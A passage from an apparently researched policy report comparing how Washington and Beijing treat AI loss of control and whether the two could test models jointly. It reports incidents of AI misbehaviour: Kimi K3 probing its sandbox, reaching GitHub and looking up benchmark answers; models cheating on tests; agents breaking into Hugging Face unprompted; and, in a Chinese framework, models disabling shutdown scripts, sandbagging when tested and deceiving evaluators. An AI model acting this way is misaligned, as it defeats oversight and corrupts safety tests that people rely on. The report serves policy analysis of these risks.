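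Researchers in Beijing have built their own test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines an evaluation of frontier risks with proposals for governing them. Most of the team belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or both. A future common test could therefore draw on at least three sets of Chinese methods, from Fudan, Shanghai and Beijing. The Fudan and Shanghai groups already disagree about what a replication test should measure.

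### The Kimi K3 incident

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights. K3 rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on industry benchmarks, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In early August, the American start-up Frontier Security announced that K3 had got out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how K3 behaved when Frontier tested it on defensive cybersecurity tasks. The model probed its environment and found it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded the official files for the benchmark it was taking and searched them for the answers. Frontier had not intended to give it internet access, but the network settings allowed some outgoing connections.

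The sandbox used Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI. Frontier described the open connection as a leak. UK AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software. Insurance Journal reports that a UK AISI representative said Frontier had offered no evidence for its account. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

K3 cheated on a test by using a connection that someone had left open. It did not have to defeat any security, and it attacked nobody. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) contrasts this with the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had hacked real companies. The Claude incidents are the closest comparison, since a misconfigured environment had also given Claude internet access, though Claude did far more with it.

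Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the episode as a sign that K3 lacks the internal restraint of other models. The evidence for this is weak, because none of these press accounts reports how often K3 looked up the answers or how an American model behaved in the same sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model, also tried to cheat in 12.6% of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

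Singer also called K3 "a very good hacking model". However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation from July by British and American government testers, found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks.

Frontier makes a stronger argument about availability. The American models in the summer's incidents were either unreleased or running with their safeguards deliberately lowered. K3 behaved this way in the version anyone can download, and Moonshot cannot recall it.

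The argument over the sandbox shows how easily a dispute could arise between governments. An American company tested a Chinese model with British software, and within days two of the three organisations publicly disagreed about who was to blame for the result. A published record of the network settings would have resolved much of the disagreement.

### What Chinese developers publish about their own tests

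Western developers have published more than Chinese developers about how they handle dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight companies against the European code of practice. It lists a safety framework (a company's policy on severe risks and how it will respond to them) for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

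Some Chinese executives have suggested that their models are not yet advanced enough to pose this problem. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk American companies were debating. He said that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". The government testers' finding on K3's hacking ability gives his view some support. The Fudan results are evidence against it, because models far behind the frontier managed to copy themselves.

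Others in the industry are more worried. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. If Qian is right, Western readers who search Chinese publications for the usual English phrases will underestimate how much of this work is under way.

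The clearest change since 2025 has come from Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, use this release as an example in their framework for open-weight models, which appeared three months later. They describe the sequence but give no evaluation scores.

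Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model before release by removing its safeguards and retraining it to bring out its most dangerous abilities. They want outside auditors to have full access to the weights. They also want the developer to compare the result with what people can already do using existing models because, in their view, a release that adds little danger needs less scrutiny. They recommend setting the limits lower than for a closed model, since a developer cannot withdraw the weights after discovering a mistake.

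However, the document does not analyse loss of control in detail. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control worse than keeping them private. This is consistent with the summer's most serious incidents, which involved closed models inside American companies or a government institute.

But the framework's reasons for caution about misuse seem to apply here too. A user can remove the training that makes a model accept being shut down just as easily as the training that makes it refuse to help with a weapon. An open-weight model also would not have to steal its own weights to replicate. Tse and colleagues keep the general framework's red lines for loss of control, so a developer that follows them should still suspend the release of a model that crosses one. They intend to add the subject if evidence appears that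 open release increases the risk.

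## Does Washington treat loss of control as a real risk?

The US government stated in a 2023 document that powerful AI models might evade human control. President Donald Trump revoked that document in January 2025, and the main federal documents since then focus on hacking, weapons and competition with China. They call for AI that the government can control but do not list loss of control among the dangers.

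Official statements differ in how binding they are. A statute binds the executive branch until Congress changes it. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can revoke it without Congress. Speeches and social media posts are not binding, although they can show what a president is likely to accept.

Washington is unlikely to open its testing to China unless it accepts that loss of control is possible, that the risk is urgent, and that it justifies working with a rival. A government could believe the risk exists without thinking it urgent, or think it urgent and still refuse to work on it with a rival.

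### The 2023 order and its repeal

The most explicit federal text on loss of control is the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Joe Biden signed that October. It defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by the harm they could do, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. A model could belong to this class even if its developer had added safeguards.

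Developers of such models had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights and share the results of their safety tests, including any on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order did not require them to test for replication, but if they did, they had to report the results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

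The order also committed the government to promoting safety and security principles with other nations, "including our competitors". That phrase would cover China, but the order presented the commitment as a general aim and did not connect it to loss of control.

A year later, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) directed the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to test at least two frontier models before release if their developers agreed. The institute had to check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. This came close to ordering federal tests for both loss of control and autonomous AI research. The memorandum also directed other agencies to run classified tests for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers,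 but it set up no classified programme for autonomy.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three days later, a new White House order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance. Trump did not rescind the 2024 memorandum until June 2026, so its instruction to test for autonomous behaviour formally remained in force for more than 16 months after he revoked the order behind it.

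### What the newer documents ask for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme on AI control, resistance to attack and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Its stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It does not suggest that such a system might resist the people using it.

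The plan's list of national security risks covers cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It treats the risks in American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess, so its main concern is a hostile country with a capable model. The plan does direct CAISI to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "other malicious behavior", but in adversaries' AI systems. It also directs American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion piece, criticised the plan for ignoring superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work.

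In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for the government to examine AI models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it does not mention loss of control or replication.

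Even this order was a compromise. Trump had cancelled an event with technology executives in May because he disliked an earlier draft. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else.

A hacking test measures a capability that a closed model would probably need to escape, but not how likely the model is to use that capability against its overseers. It would also be hard to base a joint test on the classified one, because American officials could not easily show it to their Chinese counterparts.

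The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This approach assumes a person intended the crime. In the Hugging Face break-in the following month, nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company.

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. It warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

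The administration has been stricter in practice than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. So it will restrict a model when it recognises a danger, and so far that danger has been hacking. CAISI's voluntary tests also focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

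The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued three days after the June order and which replaced Biden's memorandum, does require the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a system as controllable if people can watch what it does and correct it when necessary. A system that failed this test would nearly meet the usual definition of loss of control. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on controllability and to write standard methods for testing national-security AI.

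However, much of the memorandum's concern is about who controls AI systems. It aims to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or substantially changing an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. It also orders an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems respect the chain of command. These rules cover the government's own tools and would not apply to an agent that escaped from a commercial developer.

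Both June documents predate the summer's break-ins, so they are weaker evidence of what officials think now. A classified annex to the memorandum was due within 90 days and may go further than the public text.

### Congress and the states

As of July 2026, no federal statute required developers to test frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service still described such a requirement as something Congress might consider. It mentioned a civil rights bill that would require evaluation of some AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft that would set out security testing for frontier models.

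A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, deals with loss of control more directly. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before deploying them, and the programme would assess loss of control among other outcomes. The bill shows that at least one senator in each party considers the risk serious enough to require testing, but it has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

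California has gone further than Congress. Its Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way it could cause a catastrophe. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not meet that test, though the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

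State laws do not bind American diplomats. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for any other agreement with a foreign power. California can require companies to send it incident reports, creating a record that federal officials could use, but it cannot make the federal government share those reports with Beijing or raise the subject at a summit.

The only American laws that name loss of control are state laws, and states cannot negotiate with China. The administration is also trying to discourage states from regulating AI heavily. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (December 2025) makes states with "onerous AI laws" ineligible for some federal broadband funding.

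### Bessent's warnings and Trump's

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's lead on economic relations with China, has been more open to discussing common dangers than written US policy suggests. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that he was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China. *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), adds that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Including closed models matters for testing because the summer's most serious incidents involved them.

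Four days later, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent also said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a proposal in early October.

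None of these statements mentions loss of control. An AI incident that affects national security could involve an escaped agent or a criminal using AI to attack a power grid. The vague wording probably makes the proposal easier for both governments to discuss, but it also makes it unclear whether Bessent had runaway AI in mind.

Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," putting this above concerns about safety or jobs, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he urged Congress to support more American open-source AI and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a step toward AGI, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might hesitate to promote open-source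 AI while seeing progress toward AGI, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Bessent's positions are compatible if he thinks cooperation depends on the United States being ahead. He argued in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, and concluded that "we have to stay ahead". That view allows warnings and general exchanges about testing, but it is a reason to refuse any joint test that would help China catch up.

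Trump's public remarks have been less receptive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" That matches his June order, under which the Department of Justice prosecutes people who misuse AI. Prosecution happens after the harm, and it would do little to stop a model that broke the law without anyone telling it to.

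These remarks reject new rules but do not address whether an AI system could escape human control. Trump might think the danger is real but regulation is a bad response, or he might not take the danger seriously. At the Shenzhen talks in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). According to Thorbecke, Trump also said the two countries agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

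After the same talks, Voice of America reported that Bessent said the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement concerns how much authority people choose to give a machine. An AI system could still escape from a company's servers even if every army kept a person in charge of its weapons.

### Which claims has Washington accepted in writing?

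Current federal documents acknowledge the risk only indirectly. The government funds research on AI control and requires its own systems to be controllable, so it evidently thinks control could fail. But its concern could be ordinary malfunctions, unreliable suppliers or enemy hackers. Only the revoked Biden documents describe models evading oversight or acting maliciously on their own.

Washington has also stopped treating the risk as urgent in its written policy. The 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, and the 2024 memorandum gave the safety institute 180 days to pursue its tests. The June 2026 order sets deadlines as short as 30 days, but they are for cyber defence. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would restore some urgency if it became law.

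Written US policy has never firmly supported working with a rival. Biden's order mentioned competitors in one general sentence, and the Action Plan treats China mainly as an influence to counter. Support for cooperation now comes from Bessent's statements and the talks themselves.

Bessent has offered to work with China before the federal government has said in any current document that AI might escape control. His offer is enough for a notification system, because each country can decide for itself which incidents to report. It is a weaker basis for a joint test, since the testers would have to agree on what to look for, and American officials have no current public instructions to look for loss of control. Because the offer rests on Bessent's statements alone, it would also be easy to withdraw if he left office or the president changed his mind.

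## Does Beijing treat loss of control as a real risk?

Beijing acknowledges the risk in writing, and more explicitly than Washington now does. China's internet regulator has overseen three versions of a safety framework that describes AI systems escaping human control, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". It is less clear whether officials consider the risk urgent. None of these texts requires companies to test models for it before release, and the minister of state security did not list it separately when he named AI's main dangers in September.

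Official Chinese texts carry different kinds of authority. Laws and regulations bind companies. Xi's speeches are not law, but ministries have strong reasons to follow them because he leads the Communist Party. Technical frameworks indicate what regulators are likely to look for when they assess companies. Articles in Party journals create no duties, but they show what the Party is willing to publish under its own name.

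### Three versions of one framework

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that September, partly to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese diplomatic proposals. The framework says it cannot rule out that a future AI system would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises this as a risk of AI "competing with humans for control". A Chinese government-backed text therefore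 included autonomous replication three months before the Fudan researchers published their first experiments on it.

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, adds that AI might first go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adds a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the framework aims to protect the long-term survival of humanity, along with national security and social stability, according to China Daily (2025). This was Wang's own interpretation, but the regulator chose to publish it.

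Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. The CAC's own data and technology support centre helped write it, along with research institutes and companies, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes part of the danger as present, saying that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), with models optimising and recursively improving themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun people's ability to predict and control it.

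They also say that current models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A text box gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and some deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested. Others broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The box does not name any company, but the last example fits the Hugging Face break-in. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

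UK AISI and METR have raised the same problems, and TC260 appears to rely on much of the same evidence. If Chinese and American testers designed a common test, they could start from incidents that both sides already take seriously.

### What companies have to do

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that it is guidance regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to follow it, but can skip an expensive test without breaking the law.

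Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The generative AI rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. They do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, and autonomous AI research would begin with such models.

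Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said that China urgently needs routine professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how strong safety guardrails are, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework combines self-assessments by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. That arrangement would suit a test for loss of control, but neither official mentioned replication or resistance to shutdown.

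The most specific rules concern AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. This requirement on developers is much looser than a test that a model must pass.

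The agent guidelines mostly address products that people are already using, but the agents in the summer's worst incidents were still in testing and had no ordinary user who could overrule them. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not proposed this.

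### Xi's speech and the Party journals

Xi made his remark about human control at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, three days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. He also posed four "questions of the times", which *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, quotes in full. The first is how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. The others are about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with technology, and how everyone can benefit.

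TC260 adopted Xi's language within two months. It presented version 3.0 as a search for answers to the four questions and added his demand for human control to its principle on preventing loss of control. That principle dated from a year earlier, so the technical experts had raised the subject before Xi's speech gave it more political weight.

Chinese writers routinely quote Xi, so repetition alone is weak evidence of concern. The *Guangming Daily* article lists preventing loss of control among its goals, but it is about the gap in AI access between rich and poor countries.

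China's diplomats have been vaguer at the United Nations. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Neither statement, as The Straits Times reports it, concerns an AI system acting against its operators.

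The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是), has been much more direct. Its website published a commentary by Zhong Yan on the Hugging Face break-in four days after OpenAI traced it. Zhong compares the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the objection from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number of people who consider the risk real.

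A stronger warning appeared in the journal itself on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The passage appeared again, word for word, on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November, after the summit, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

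### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in the government magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) that named six risks of AI. His ministry runs China's main civilian spy agency.

| Risk | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use AI to spread rumours and fake media |
| Cyberattacks | States and groups use advanced models to find flaws and automate attacks |
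| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products |
| Technological monopoly | Countries with an AI lead use trade restrictions, standards and closed systems to hold others back |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions leave responsibility unclear |
| Military change | Armed forces use AI for intelligence, decisions and targeting |

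In most of these cases, people or foreign states use AI to do harm. The fifth comes closest to loss of control, but Chen's concern there is bias, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology. When discussing cyberattacks, he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign that AI is transforming hacking. He treats this capability as something other countries could use against China, although a Mythos model had attacked a real software project that summer without anyone telling it to.

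*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a blog of translations from Chinese, emphasises the Ministry of State Security's fear for the Party's leadership and the socialist system. Networks of AI accounts that sound human could produce persuasive political messages at industrial scale. Testing whether a model can copy itself would not measure this danger.

A spy agency will naturally focus on enemies, so Chen's list is only limited evidence about the rest of the government. The list could still matter for joint testing, because a counter-espionage ministry would probably have a say in whether foreign testers could access a Chinese model. Chen also called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), and such a system could cover loss of control if other agencies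 pressed for it.

### Growing alarm, or a technology to be managed?

Analysts disagree about how much the warnings reveal. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan also considers the November passage in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

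Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, thinks Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile". He says in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, a September 2026 AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, that Chinese policy is more focused on present harms and that Beijing views AI as "ultimately manageable through regulation". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise describes most Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable.

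Some Party writing supports Tse's description. Yang Jianlei (2026), in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), argues that AI is a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. Yang warns that treating AI as a kind of subject, or panicking about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic mistakes. The article appeared five months before the warning in *Qiushi*, so Party journals do not all take the same position.

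A government can believe that AI is governable and still worry about losing control of it, just as governments that regard cars as manageable still require brakes and crash tests. Worrying that a model might disable its own shutdown script doesn't require believing that the model is conscious. Tse himself says that jumps in capability, the summer's incidents and the automation of AI development have made the subject a higher priority for Beijing.

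Beijing may also talk about safety partly to improve its diplomatic position. The first framework served a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai that *Qiushi* presents as China's response to calls from developing countries. In the July commentary, Zhong compares China favorably with both the United States and the European Union, using the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the American approach pays too little attention to safety and faulting the EU for regulating too strictly.

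Diplomacy explains only part of Beijing's interest in loss of control. TC260 wrote in detail about models that hide their abilities from testers, a subject with little propaganda value. It was also writing about loss of control two years before American models broke into other companies' systems and gave Beijing something easy to criticize.

A government that took the risk seriously might be expected to accept some burdens on its own companies, but there is little public sign of this so far. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". TC260 asked for vigilance about recursive self-improvement in September, but its guidance cannot stop either company. Beijing has gone further than Washington in describing the danger, but has done little more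 than Washington to make companies test for it.

### Slowing down, and working with Washington

Beijing rejects American calls to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, and its researchers had warned of human extinction. In September, China's state-run *Global Times* attacked the company's calls as a "Cold War" tactic, as The Straits Times summarized it. Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Chen was warning of threats to China's own political stability at the same time.

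The refusal is consistent with the framework, which calls AI development the "first priority" while promising to study shared norms for catastrophic risks. When reporters asked Trump about a coordinated slowdown, he also refused, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Beijing suspects that a slowdown would make that lead permanent.

A joint test would not have to slow anyone down, but Chinese officials may suspect that it is a disguised pause in development, because the obvious next step after finding that a model could escape would be to delay that model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology. He also thinks both countries are developing a more realistic, shared understanding of the risks, which makes cooperation more urgent.

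*Qiushi*'s November article contains the clearest Chinese argument for working with a rival on this. Qing writes that the risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone. Qing names joint risk assessment (联合风险评估) as one of the key areas in which cooperation has stalled, along with controls on military AI and the sharing of open-source technology. Qing also complains that countries have no basis for recognizing each other's standards for auditing algorithms and grading risks. A shared assessment would need arrangements close to these.

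Qing blames the lack of progress on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, clearly meaning the United States above all. Qing does not propose joint testing of any model or explain what a joint assessment would examine. As an argument in a Party journal, the article also does not commit the government to anything.

Unlike Bessent, Chinese officials can cite current official texts that name loss of control, but those texts contain no offer to test models with the United States. TC260's framework would also complicate the talks, because it lists "unilateral coercive measures" such as export controls among the security risks of AI. Chinese negotiators who started from that list could ask Washington to discuss its chip restrictions before either side had tested a model.

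## Do "safety", "security" and "loss of control" translate?

These terms translate only in part. "Loss of control" has a close Chinese equivalent, *shikong* (失控), though Chinese writers apply it to more situations than Americans do. "Safety" and "security" are harder to translate because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. "Controllable" may be the most misleading term, though it seems easy to translate, because in Chinese policy it can describe either a machine under human control or a technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

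### One word for safety and security

English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and misbehaving models, and "security" for protection against enemies such as hackers and spies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that added words often narrow the meaning, as in *guojia anquan* (国家安全), national security, and *wangluo anquan* (网络安全), cybersecurity. When Chinese officials discuss the international AI safety summits, the context suggests they mean "safety". In a domestic Chinese text, "AI *anquan*" may mean either or both.

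Translators sometimes need both "security" and "safety" to translate *anquan* in a single title, as in the draft national standard "Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". According to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the draft is mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A related standard, which CSET also translated, requires a security assessment of the hardware supply chain.

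Other translators use both "safety" and "security". In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title (人工智能安全承诺) contains only *anquan*, while the English version uses "AI safety and security". TC260 likewise wrote of "safety and security risks" in the English text of its first governance framework. Using both words is accurate, but a foreign reader can't tell from them which risks the writer had in mind.

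Analysts disagree about how to read that pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it showed a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that Chinese standards from March 2025 put political security first. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to those standards.

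The objection is a good reason to ask what a Chinese company means when it says a model passed its safety tests. It is less convincing as a claim about official thinking in general, because TC260's frameworks use the same word and also cover loss of control.

### What counts as *shikong*?

*Shikong* literally means "lose control", and TC260 uses it in the phrase *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), "preventing loss of control". The most careful attempt to define it for AI is *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In it, the military law specialist Li Qiang found no established definition in Chinese literature and proposed that an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

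A matching entry by American experts in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines loss of control as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes.

An agent that copied itself to a rented server and ignored its owner would meet both definitions. They probably differ on a customer-service agent that misreads its instructions and sends refunds to the wrong people, if a manager switches it off at once. Li's definition covers this case because the agent failed to pursue the intended objective. The American definition probably does not, because the manager never lost the ability to direct the agent. Neither definition requires the loss to last, so both are easier to meet than the Singapore document's.

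Li also includes a type of *shikong* that Americans would call misuse. The entry draws on TC260's second framework to describe losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Terrorists get this knowledge from a model, which may be doing exactly what its users ask. An American institute that requested China's test results on *shikong* could receive a study of bioweapons questions.

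Li thinks two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy, which might help both sides. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it equips the group and helps organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. OpenAI arguably had overall control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since it launched and equipped them, but it had no effective control over the attack because nobody ordered it.

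### Controllable by whom?

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". TC260's second framework says AI should evolve in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner" (安全、可靠、可控). Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in China Daily that this includes keeping AI firmly under human control.

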